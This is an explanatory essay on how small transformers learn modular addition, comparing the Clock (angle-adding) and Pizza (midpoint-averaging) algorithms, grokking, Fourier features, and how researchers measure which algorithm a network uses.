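# Clock and Pizza: different learned algorithms for modular addition, and what they show about what a system computes

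## Modular addition, small transformers and the question of what they compute

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Small neural networks can learn it from examples, and researchers use it as a test case for working out how a trained network computes its answers internally. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks of nearly the same design, all of which answer every sum correctly, can use different algorithms. In their account, some networks add angles (the Clock algorithm) and others average two points on a circle (the Pizza algorithm). Two papers by overlapping teams have since replied that all these networks run a single algorithm: *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025)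 and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025).

Both sides agree on the networks' answers but disagree about what else two systems must share to count as computing the same thing. This matters to interpretability researchers because many of them hope that networks trained on the same task come to similar internal solutions (the universality hypothesis). If two tiny networks can learn addition in unrelated ways, an explanation of one network may be of little use for understanding the next.

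### The task

A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts 3 hours ends at 1 o'clock. Thirteen is one more than twelve, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Mathematicians write 0 where a clock face has 12, and for a modulus p the numbers run from 0 to p − 1. Zhong and colleagues set p = 59, which makes 40 + 30 equal 11, since 70 exceeds 59 by 11.

With p = 59 there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, each with one right answer among 59 candidates. A researcher can therefore test a trained network on every question, and two networks that get all 3,481 right give the same answer to every possible question. No one can test a language model on every possible question, so a good test score leaves open how the model would have done on the others. Millière and Buckner (2024) add in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that the test items may have leaked into the training data.

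In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave their networks each number as a separate symbol without digits, size or order, and the later work does the same. The networks are trained on some of the sums and tested on the rest, so they have to fill in the blanks of a table, a task Power and colleagues compare to solving a Sudoku.

One odd consequence, they point out, is that a network trained on bare symbols cannot distinguish multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo a prime p from addition modulo p − 1. For example, if the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are renamed 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, the table for multiplication modulo 5 becomes the table for addition modulo 4, so 2 × 4 = 3 becomes 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 × 4 = 1 becomes 2 + 2 = 0. Even the statement that a network adds therefore depends on how someone interprets its symbols.

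### One sum through the network

The networks are single-layer transformers, small versions of the type of neural network behind current language models. The version that Zhong and colleagues trained most often processes the sum 40 + 30 in four stages.

The problem 40 + 30 enters the network as two tokens, one for 40 and one for 30. For each of the 59 symbols, the network stores a list of 128 numbers called the symbol's embedding. It first looks up the embeddings of the two tokens, then adds to each another list that marks whether the token came first or second. The embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them.

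So far the vectors for 40 and 30 have not been combined. Attention is the part of a transformer that mixes information between input positions. At the position of the second token, where the network will produce its answer, each of four attention heads computes a weight for each position, multiplies the linearly transformed vectors by those weights and adds them up. The total is then added to the vector already at that position. In a standard transformer the weights depend on the input, so 40 with 30 may produce a different mixture from 40 with 31. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with uniform attention, where the weights are fixed and equal, so this stage only adds the transformed vectors. Their main example of the Clock uses standard attention, and their main example of the Pizza uses uniform attention.

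The mixed vector then goes to the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers it receives and adds a constant to get its preactivation. The ReLU function then replaces negative preactivations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a network with uniform attention, ReLU is the only step between embedding and output that goes beyond weighted addition, so anything the network does that weighted addition cannot do must happen there.

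A final set of weights converts the result into 59 scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer from 0 to 58. The network's output is the candidate with the highest logit. The network gets the sum right if 11 has the highest logit, and the size of its lead does not affect accuracy.

Such a network has about 200,000 adjustable numbers, based on the dimensions that Zhong and colleagues give. They trained each network on a random 80 percent of the 3,481 sums, going through them 20,000 times, and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. Most of the networks got every test sum right. They excluded the rest from their comparison, so the perfect accuracy of the networks they compared is not evidence of how reliably such networks learn.

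### Grokking

A network with 200,000 adjustable numbers can easily store fewer than 3,000 answers one by one, and at first networks of this kind do roughly that. Power and colleagues discovered that with much more training, they may also learn to answer problems they weren't trained on. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It was almost perfect on that half within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. They named this late jump from memorization to generalization "grokking".

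Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined the internals of one-layer transformers as they learned modular addition. They trained the networks on 30 percent of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 and tested them on the rest. The networks soon fitted the training sums but at first did badly on the test sums, coming close to 100 percent only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. The internal change was much more gradual. The networks first memorized the training answers, then developed a general mechanism alongside them while the test score stayed low. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, then removed the memorized answers, and the test score rose steeply only during this cleanup.

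A network may thus contain most of a working procedure before its answers give any sign of it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extracted wave patterns from the weights of trained networks and used them to build idealized networks, which reached 95.8 percent accuracy where the originals scored 0.40 percent. It concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. That is a strong reading, since whoever builds the idealized network also supplies some of the order in it, but the gap between the two scores is hard to attribute to chance.

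Researchers are still studying why the delay lasts as long as it does, including in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026). Even the role of weight decay is unclear. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar pressure, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their most extreme example. Others have looked for grokking in language models, where practiced and unseen questions cannot be neatly separated. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) adapts the definition, partly because a language model is trained on most of its text only about once. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) finds a similar lag in how small models learn grammar, but its substitute test set cannot rule out earlier exposure to the grammatical rule being tested.

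A network that has seen 30 percent of the modular addition table and fills in the other 70 percent without error cannot be looking up those answers, so it must have some general way of getting them. Power and colleagues had already found a hint of what it might be. When they plotted the learned output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the symbols fell into a circular order, even though the symbols themselves carried no information about numerical order.

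### Function, algorithm and implementation

Suppose two people add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them one at a time (1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10 and so on), which takes 99 additions. The other uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, where n is the last number, multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. Both get 5,050, and they would agree for any other n. They compute the same function, meaning the same pairing of inputs with outputs.

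They do so by different algorithms, and we can observe the difference. After adding 10, the person working term by term has 55 on the paper. If someone secretly changes it to 56, the final answer will be 5,051. The person using the formula never writes down a 55 that could be changed, and has 10,100 as an intermediate result instead. If n doubles, adding term by term takes roughly twice as much work, while the formula still takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving. Either person could use a pencil, an abacus or a pocket calculator, and this choice of physical means is the implementation.

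The neuroscientist David Marr made this division famous in *Vision* (1982), where he held that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level describes how physical parts carry out those steps. Millière and Buckner place mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks, at the algorithmic level. They hold that a system's inputs and outputs are not enough to show the mechanism between them, so researchers have to look inside the system and intervene on its parts.

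For a network trained on modular addition, two of the levels are easy to specify. The function is the table of 3,481 answers, and the implementation is a particular set of weights and neurons running on a chip. The algorithm is harder to specify because training produced the weights and nobody wrote an algorithm. Researchers have to decide which differences between two sets of weights count as a difference in algorithm.

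Two different networks sometimes seem clearly to run the same algorithm. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and measured how widely the computation was spread over a layer of 256 neurons. Ordinary training gave an effective count of about 154 neurons. When they made the learning signal equally strong for every neuron, the count rose to about 254, and accuracy on unseen sums fell by about two percentage points. Both kinds of network still passed the researchers' checks for the same computation with periodic waves, so Sager and colleagues describe one algorithm in circuits of different size. Few would object, since using more neurons for a procedure does not make it a different procedure.

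It is hard to say whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms or different implementations of one. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two versions of breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of points by visiting all the neighbors of a starting point, then all the neighbors of those, and so on. One programmer may keep track of the points in a linked list and another in a queue. The machine code will differ a good deal, but both programs would still be listed in a textbook as one algorithm. Zhong and colleagues treat the difference between Clock and Pizza as a difference in algorithm, closer to the difference between adding term by term and using the formula. Marr's scheme does not settle the disagreement, because it includes a level for the algorithm but no rule for how coarsely to describe one, and a sufficiently coarse description will make almost any two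 methods of addition look alike.

The question of what a small transformer computes raises an older disagreement in philosophy about what makes it true that a system computes one thing and not another. Interpretationists hold that a system computes or believes whatever the best overall interpretation attributes to it. Realists, in the sense used here, hold that its internal causal structure determines what it computes or believes, however people interpret it.

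## The Clock algorithm: adding numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues analyzed a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 and concluded that it worked by adding angles. They called the procedure Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock. The network places each number at a point on a circle, combines the two points into a third whose angle is the sum of their angles, and picks the candidate answer closest to that third point.

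### From numbers to angles and back

The algorithm uses a frequency k, the whole number of times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. Adding 1 to a number moves its point around the circle by an angle w = 2πk/p, or 360k/p degrees. First, the embedding maps a to the point (cos wa, sin wa) on the circle, and b to (cos wb, sin wb).

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. A full turn leads back to the same point, so adding the angles gives the remainder without a separate step.

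The network has the coordinates of the points, though, and adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles. (The Pizza algorithm makes do with that simpler sum.) The second step of the Clock therefore uses the angle-sum identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The point for 10 is (0.5, −0.87) and the point for 3 is (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The resulting point, (0.87, 0.5), lies at the expected angle of 30°. Every term on the right side of the identities multiplies a feature of a by a feature of b, which weighted addition alone cannot do.

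The third step gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

This step needs only weighted addition, because cos wc and sin wc are constants for each candidate c, and the network can store them as output weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. In the example, candidate 1 scores 1, its neighbors 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

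### Why the network uses several frequencies

With p = 113, the points on the circle are much closer together. At k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbors score 0.998. Changing k does not help. Because 113 is prime, every k from 1 to 112 puts the same 113 evenly spaced points in a different order, so some wrong answer always scores 0.998. At k = 14, it is the answer 8 places away, since 14 × 8 = 112, which is one short of 113. A lead of 0.002 would be enough with exact arithmetic, but small errors in the features could easily erase it, and training rewards a larger lead.

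Adding scores across frequencies helps separate the right answer from the wrong ones, because different wrong answers score high at different frequencies. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, the answer 8 places from the right one scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. The answer 16 places away scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those frequencies, but about −0.65 at k = 52. (They print −0.56, which does not match their formula.) Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. If the five frequencies in their main network counted equally, the right answer would total 5, and the best wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, would total about 2.6.

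### The evidence from the network

Nanda and colleagues' main network reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. It has the same dimensions as the network that processed 40 + 30 above, apart from the larger modulus. They trained it for 40,000 passes.

They looked for waves in the weights with the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves and gives the strength of each. A list of 113 numbers has 56 distinct frequencies, since frequencies k and 113 − k are the same wave. The trained embedding had significant strength at only six of them, and the rest of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

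The weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits also consist almost entirely of sines and cosines of those five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55 percent by size. The output therefore depends on ten combinations of neurons, two per frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that each combination closely follows cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b), which accounts for 93 to 98 percent of its variance. They then fitted the logits with a sum of five terms of the form cos w(a + b − c), using one coefficient per frequency. With only these five coefficients, the formula explains 95 percent of the variance in more than 1.4 million logits (113 for each of 12,769 sums).

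A good fit could still describe something the network does not use. Nanda and colleagues therefore ran ablations, removing parts of the computation and measuring the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When they kept only 40 of the 12,769 Fourier components, the loss fell by 70 percent. Removing the ten combinations of neurons raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

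The drop in loss suggests that the discarded components were mostly noise. The drop is small in absolute terms, since the loss was already around 0.0000002. Removing the key frequencies does a lot of damage, which is better evidence that the network depends on them.

Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights gave similar results, each with three or four different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of sums used in training. They concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalized uses some variation of the algorithm. But the formula fits some networks much better than others. It explains 98 or 99 percent of the variance in the logits in several networks, but 63.9 percent in one that was trained on 80 percent of the sums and has only two frequencies, so "some variation"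 may include considerable departures from the formula.

### Where the multiplication happens

The first and third steps of the Clock are visible in the weights, but the second step, which computes the products, is harder to identify.

Attention can supply some of these products, because it multiplies input-dependent weights by vectors that also depend on the input. In the main network, the attention weights follow waves in a and b. Two of the four heads supply products, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads both follow frequency 42, but their weights add up to about one and their outputs are nearly the same apart from those weights, so their products cancel, leaving a strengthened copy of the embeddings. The products at 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the MLP.

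ReLU neurons do not multiply their inputs. A curved function can produce products from sums, as squaring does in (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². The graph of ReLU is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so a single neuron can at best roughly approximate this. Many neurons together might do better, but Nanda and colleagues do not derive how.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two such terms, explains more than 85 percent of the variance in the neuron's output. Replacing the actual outputs of those 433 neurons with the formula raised the loss by only 3 percent and did not change accuracy. Keeping only the parts of the formula that correspond to cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) reduced the loss by 77 percent.

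So the products are in the MLP's output, and the rest of the network can work from them alone. We can only infer from this result that the MLP computes them using the angle-sum identities. A later account describes the neurons as jointly performing numerical integration, and some critics deny that trained networks use the Clock at all.

### When the algorithm forms during training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five key frequencies, they went back and tracked them through training using two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only the key frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely raise the loss of a network that has only memorized its answers, because memorized answers are spread over all frequencies.

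The network memorized the training sums until about pass 1,400, and the excluded loss fell along with the training loss. From 1,400 to 9,400, a phase called circuit formation, the excluded loss rose while the training and test losses stayed flat. The network gave the same answers on the training sums but relied more and more on the five frequencies to get them. The restricted loss began to fall in the same period. The cleanup by weight decay followed from 9,400 to 14,000, and the test loss dropped suddenly during it.

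Both measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, so they can trace its progress afterwards but cannot predict it. Networks trained on at least 60 percent of the sums generalized immediately and still learned to use Fourier multiplication, so the algorithm does not require the long delay.

### Fourier features in other networks

Several 2026 papers looked for the same waves in networks of other designs. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained two MLPs and a transformer on addition modulo 97. One MLP used ReLU, while the other MLP and the transformer used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The five strongest frequencies accounted for 75.6 percent of the total strength in the ReLU MLP's embeddings, 74.7 percent in the GELU MLP's and 98.5 percent in the transformer's. One of the transformer's five was frequency 0, which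 is a constant and does not wind around a circle.

Manir and Rupa call sparse Fourier representations a universal property of networks that have grokked modular addition, but they analyzed only one training run per design, which is weak evidence for universality. Their two MLPs share the frequencies 6 and 21, which they take as a sign of a common solution. However, both runs used the same random seed, and Nanda and colleagues found different frequencies with different seeds. The embeddings also show only how a network represents the numbers. A network could place them on circles and then combine the points differently from the Clock.

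*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) goes further and examines how the points are combined. It studies a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by gradually removing noise. The letters A to W stand for 0 to 22, and the network sees pictures of two letters and has to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. Given W and C, for example, it should draw B, since 22 + 2 = 24, which is 1 modulo 23.

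With one picture per letter, Kim and colleagues found waves of frequency 1, 3, 7 and 9 in the attention layer. Just after that layer, before the next non-linear function, products of waves in a and b had largely replaced the separate waves. These products matched the angle-sum identities, which explained 87 to 96 percent of the variance. Attention seems to do the multiplying, which is closer to the Clock as written than the main network of Nanda and colleagues, where the MLP has to supply products at three frequencies. However, Kim and colleagues estimated where to look for the sum from activations recorded with the correct picture already in place, so the match does not show that the network reads off the sum in the same way.

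With 256 different pictures of each letter, the one-layer network failed to generalize until the researchers added a block of neurons before attention. It then reached 94 percent accuracy. When they inserted a picture of a wrong letter early in the drawing process, the network could still correct it. When they inserted it at step 20 of 50 or later, the network never did. The circular arrangement of the numbers also disappeared as the drawing went on.

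### Why training selects waves

Two papers examine why training finds wave-based solutions to modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the frequencies a network learns depend on its random starting weights. Several frequencies compete in each neuron, and the one with the most favorable start comes to dominate. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that, in a generalized form of modular addition, each neuron's weights also end up with a single frequency.

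Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that the first of these analyses presupposes what it should explain, because it describes the weights as waves. They start from the training data instead. When the first number is 3, the answer is the second number shifted by 3 places around the circle. Shifting a wave changes only its starting point (its phase), while shifting most other patterns produces a different pattern. They show that while the weights are small, the main forces of training consist of such shifts, so each frequency grows or shrinks almost independently of the others.

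A neuron in their two-layer network has three sets of weights, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. At each frequency, the growth of one set depends on the product of the other two, so a frequency that starts ahead grows faster than the others until it dominates the neuron. Weight decay shrinks the neurons in which no frequency grows quickly enough. In the remaining neurons, the phases of the two input waves add up to the phase of the output wave, so the weights come to contain a sum of angles.

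They tested the account on a small network for addition modulo 7. About half of its 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93 percent of these it was the one that the simplified equations predicted. Only three distinct frequencies were possible, so a third would have matched by chance. Their test on a different task provides stronger evidence. For XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary, the same reasoning predicts patterns of plus and minus ones (the Hadamard basis) instead of waves, and the trained networks developed these patterns.

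In the theory, the multiplication step depends on the activation function having a squared term near zero, which turns sums into products. Tanh has no such term, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, networks with tanh generalized very poorly, while networks that squared their inputs did well. Networks with ReLU also did well, although ReLU has a corner at zero that puts it outside the main derivation, so Wang and colleagues have to treat it separately. But Manir and Rupa trained four-layer networks with tanh that did generalize, in three of five runs at one setting and two of five at another, so the requirement may not hold for deeper networks.

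In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own need not settle on a single frequency. An earlier theorem derived Fourier features from the fact that training tends to widen the right answer's lead over the others, but Memana points out that the theorem assumes a network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113.

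In many classification tasks, training pushes the classes as far apart as possible, which for 97 classes takes 96 dimensions. Here the numbers end up on a circle, which needs only two, even though there is room to keep them further apart. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, attribute this to weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Spreading the classes out in 96 dimensions reduces the error by a bounded amount, while the reduction in weight size from using a circle grows with the number of classes, so even mild weight decay favors the circle. In their account, the output weights form a circle first, and the embeddings follow because the training updates they receive all lie in the same plane. The theory starts from that plane and covers only a single circle. The networks that Nanda and colleagues examined at p = 113 mostly used three to five frequencies, and at that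 modulus a single circle would put the right answer only 0.002 ahead of the next-best answer.

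## The Pizza algorithm: averaging two points on the circle

Learned attention can supply some of the products the Clock needs, but uniform attention cannot. Zhong and colleagues found that a network with uniform attention still placed the numbers on circles, but its logits fitted a different formula from the Clock's. They named this procedure the Pizza because it uses points throughout the inside of the circle, while the Clock uses only points on the rim.

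"The Clock and the Pizza" bases its case for two algorithms mainly on two networks. It classifies Model A, which has uniform attention, as a Pizza and Model B, which has learned attention, as a Clock.

### The midpoint

Both algorithms start by placing a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb. The Pizza then takes the average of the two points, which requires only weighted addition. School trigonometry gives the coordinates of this midpoint:

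(cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin wa + sin wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

Both lines contain the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), which depends only on a − b. Its absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the center. The remaining factors give the direction, w(a + b)/2, which is half the angle of the sum. If the shared factor is negative, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction.

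On the 12-hour clock, 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1), so their midpoint is (0.25, 0.067). It lies 0.26 from the center in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1, which is the right answer. The formula gives the direction as 13 × 15° = 195° and the shared factor as −0.26, which describes the same point. Doubling 195° gives 390°, again the position of 1, so the network gets the same answer from either of the two opposite directions.

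Other pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the center. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is at 15°, 0.97 from the center. The midpoint of 2 and 11 is also at 15°, but 0.71 from the center, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the other side, at 195°. Each of the 12 answers has its own line, and neighboring lines are 15° apart. The points closest to one line form two opposite slices, so the pizza has 24 slices (2p in general). The network has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

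### Doubling the angle

Weighted addition cannot double an angle, but absolute values come close. Zhong and colleagues use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17. If x and y are the coordinates of the midpoint, the approximation gives

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b)

|x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin w(a + b)

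The second line is the first with the axes rotated by 45°. ReLU neurons can compute these absolute values exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The last step, scoring each candidate c, is the same as in the Clock and gives the logit

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The Clock's logit is only the second factor. For 10 + 3, the two approximations are 0.183 and 0.095, while exact doubling would give 0.224 and 0.129. The approximations put the resulting point at 27° instead of 30°, but candidate 1 still has the highest score, at 0.206, compared with 0.183 for candidate 0 and 0.174 for candidate 2.

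Trained networks combine many more than four absolute values. In a related network with no attention and two layers of neurons, Zhong and colleagues counted 44 neurons serving the first circle and combined their outputs using the network's weights. For a midpoint in direction t, the result was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), a scaled and shifted cosine of the doubled angle. This confirms that the neurons double the angle, but it doesn't explain why those weights do so.

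Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, supplied an explanation. In their account, each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction ψ, and its output weights raise the score most for candidates at the angle 2ψ. On the 12-hour clock, a neuron tuned to 15° favors candidate 1, and so does a neuron tuned to 195°. If the directions of the neurons are spread evenly around the circle, adding up their contributions approximates an integral over the full circle:

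∫ ReLU(cos(t − ψ)) · cos(wc − 2ψ) dψ = (2/3) · cos(2t − wc)

With t = w(a + b)/2, the right side is proportional to cos w(a + b − c). This is the numerical integration mentioned earlier. With infinitely many neurons, the doubling would be exact.

In Yip and colleagues' main network, the output angle of almost every neuron is twice its input angle, and the sum over neurons differs from the integral by only 3 to 5 percent. They also derived an upper limit on this error from the weights, without running the network on every sum. The limit is loose, between 48 and 70 percent, but it shows that their description applies to the weights as well as the outputs.

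They trained 150 more networks to see how general this is. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, excluding neurons whose largest component was a constant. In 78 of those 100, doubling the input angle predicted the output angle well at every main frequency, so the integration account fits about half of the networks cleanly. Another 27 networks come close, with mismatched frequencies in fewer than ten of their 512 neurons.

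### Opposite points

The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The right answers are 8 and 10, but both pairs give the network the same point, (0, 0), where every candidate answer scores zero. The Clock algorithm does not have this problem because it adds the angles, and the sum of two angles is well defined however far apart the points are.

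With p = 59, no two points are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. At k = 1, the midpoint of 0 and 29 is only 0.027 from the center, so slight noise could change its direction completely. The network can avoid this problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For the sum 0 + 26, the midpoint is 0.027 from the center on the first circle, but 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third, so the network can use those two to find the answer. Extra frequencies widen the right answer's lead in the Clock, but the Pizza also needs them because each circle is nearly useless for some sums.

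More circles of this kind would not help on the 12-hour clock, because 12 is even. At odd frequencies, 1 and 7 are still opposite. At even frequencies, the candidate answers 2 and 8 share a point, so the network cannot distinguish them.

Zhong and colleagues found another remedy in Model A, which they call an accompanying pizza: a companion circle with twice the frequency of a main circle. On this circle, the midpoint of a and b has the coordinates

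cos w(a − b) · (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b))

where w is still the angle per step on the main circle. The midpoint already points along w(a + b), so the network does not have to double anything. It reverses the sign and adds −cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c) to the logit. If a and b are opposite on the main circle, cos w(a − b) is −1, and the companion contributes at full strength with the right sign. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 both move to 60° on the companion circle. Reversing the sign gives 240°, the position of 8. For 2 and 8, the same steps give 120° and then 300°, the position of 10.

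All three main circles of Model A have companions, but the finished network hardly depends on them. Removing the companions lowers accuracy from 100 to 99.7 percent, and the companions alone reach only 16.7 percent. In a uniform-attention network trained for only 600 passes, removing a similar circle lowered accuracy more, from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions form early to compensate for the weak spots and that weight decay later shrinks them.

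The companions have a larger effect in the networks of Yip and colleagues. In about 84 percent of those networks' neurons, the second-strongest frequency is twice the main one. The complete logits of their main network fit the Clock formula better (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit) than the Pizza formula (0.86), even though the network has uniform attention and should be a typical Pizza. When they kept only the contribution from the absolute-value part of ReLU, the Pizza formula fit better (0.99) than the Clock formula (0.85).

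When added to the Pizza's contribution, the companion raises the logits where the Pizza is weak and lowers them where it is strong. The Pizza's factor alone ranges from 0 to 1. With a companion at 0.42 times its strength, the combined factor is between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, so the logits depend much less on the difference between a and b. A network can therefore average points and double angles internally while its logits look like a Clock's. The companions may have remained stronger in Yip and colleagues' networks because they used much weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues and trained for half as many passes, but neither team tested this.

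### Evidence from Model A and Model B

Under the Clock formula, the logit of the right answer should be the same for every sum. Under the Pizza formula, it should be high when a and b are close together on the circle and low when they are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues found that this logit clearly depended on a − b in Model A, and found no such pattern in Model B.

They then tested the networks by removing circles from the embedding. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In both networks, the first two of these directions contain one circle, the next two another, and so on. In circle isolation, they kept one such pair, discarded the rest of the embedding and ran the otherwise unchanged network.

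With one circle, Model A computes 32.8 percent of sums correctly, and its accuracy falls to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected if it fails on nearly opposite points. With the first six components, which contain three circles, it reaches 91.4 percent. Model B reaches 100 percent with its first six components, and its accuracy after isolation does not depend on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues elsewhere give 99.7 percent for Model A's three main circles and do not explain the discrepancy. The higher figure seems to come from removing only the companion circles from the embedding. It would make Model A nearly as robust as Model B with three circles, so the failures with a single circle are better evidence that the two models differ.

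They also compared the formulas with all of Model A's logits, including those of wrong answers. When they isolated each of the three main circles in turn, the Pizza formula explained 99.2 to 99.3 percent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent. Because the formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the Clock formula would explain about 80 percent even for a perfect Pizza, so the 75 percent does not mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock.

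The isolation results are stronger evidence than the good fit, because Zhong and colleagues changed the network and it failed on the kind of sums where the Pizza formula predicts failure. The evidence that Model B is a Clock is weaker. They report the comparison of formulas only for Model A, and for Model B they rely largely on its similarity to the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. After isolation, Model B's logits for correct answers vary with a + b, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network adds the angles almost perfectly and that the variation comes from the final scoring step.

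### Two measures for sorting networks

To classify large numbers of networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues turned two of these differences into measures. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings:

s = average of sim(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b) over a sample of triples (a, b, c)

Q_abc is the logit of candidate c for the inputs a and b, and E_a and E_b are the embeddings of those inputs. Each gradient, written with ∂, lists how much the logit changes when each number in the embedding changes slightly. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for gradients that point in opposite directions. Zhong and colleagues used 100 random triples (a, b, c).

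In the Pizza, the logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so its gradients with respect to the two embeddings are identical and s is 1. In the Clock, the gradient for a depends on b and the gradient for b depends on a. At one frequency, their similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages zero over all pairs. Model A scores 99.37 percent and Model B 33.36 percent, so Model B is well above the zero of an ideal Clock.

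Model A's score is almost entirely a result of its uniform attention, since any algorithm in a network with that design would have nearly symmetric gradients. The score rules out the Clock formula for Model A, but it does not show whether the model uses the Pizza or another procedure that also starts from the sum of the embeddings.

The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of right answers. L_ab is the logit of the right answer for a and b, and std is the standard deviation:

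q = (average over all differences d of std of L_ab among pairs with b − a = d) / (std of L_ab among all pairs)

If the logit depends only on the difference between a and b, it does not vary among pairs with the same difference, and q is 0. If the logit depends little on the difference, q is close to 1. Model A scores 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for Pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for Clocks. A perfect Clock would have no score, because its logits for right answers would all be equal and q would be zero divided by zero. For a network that resembles a Clock, q therefore reflects how its imperfections are distributed.

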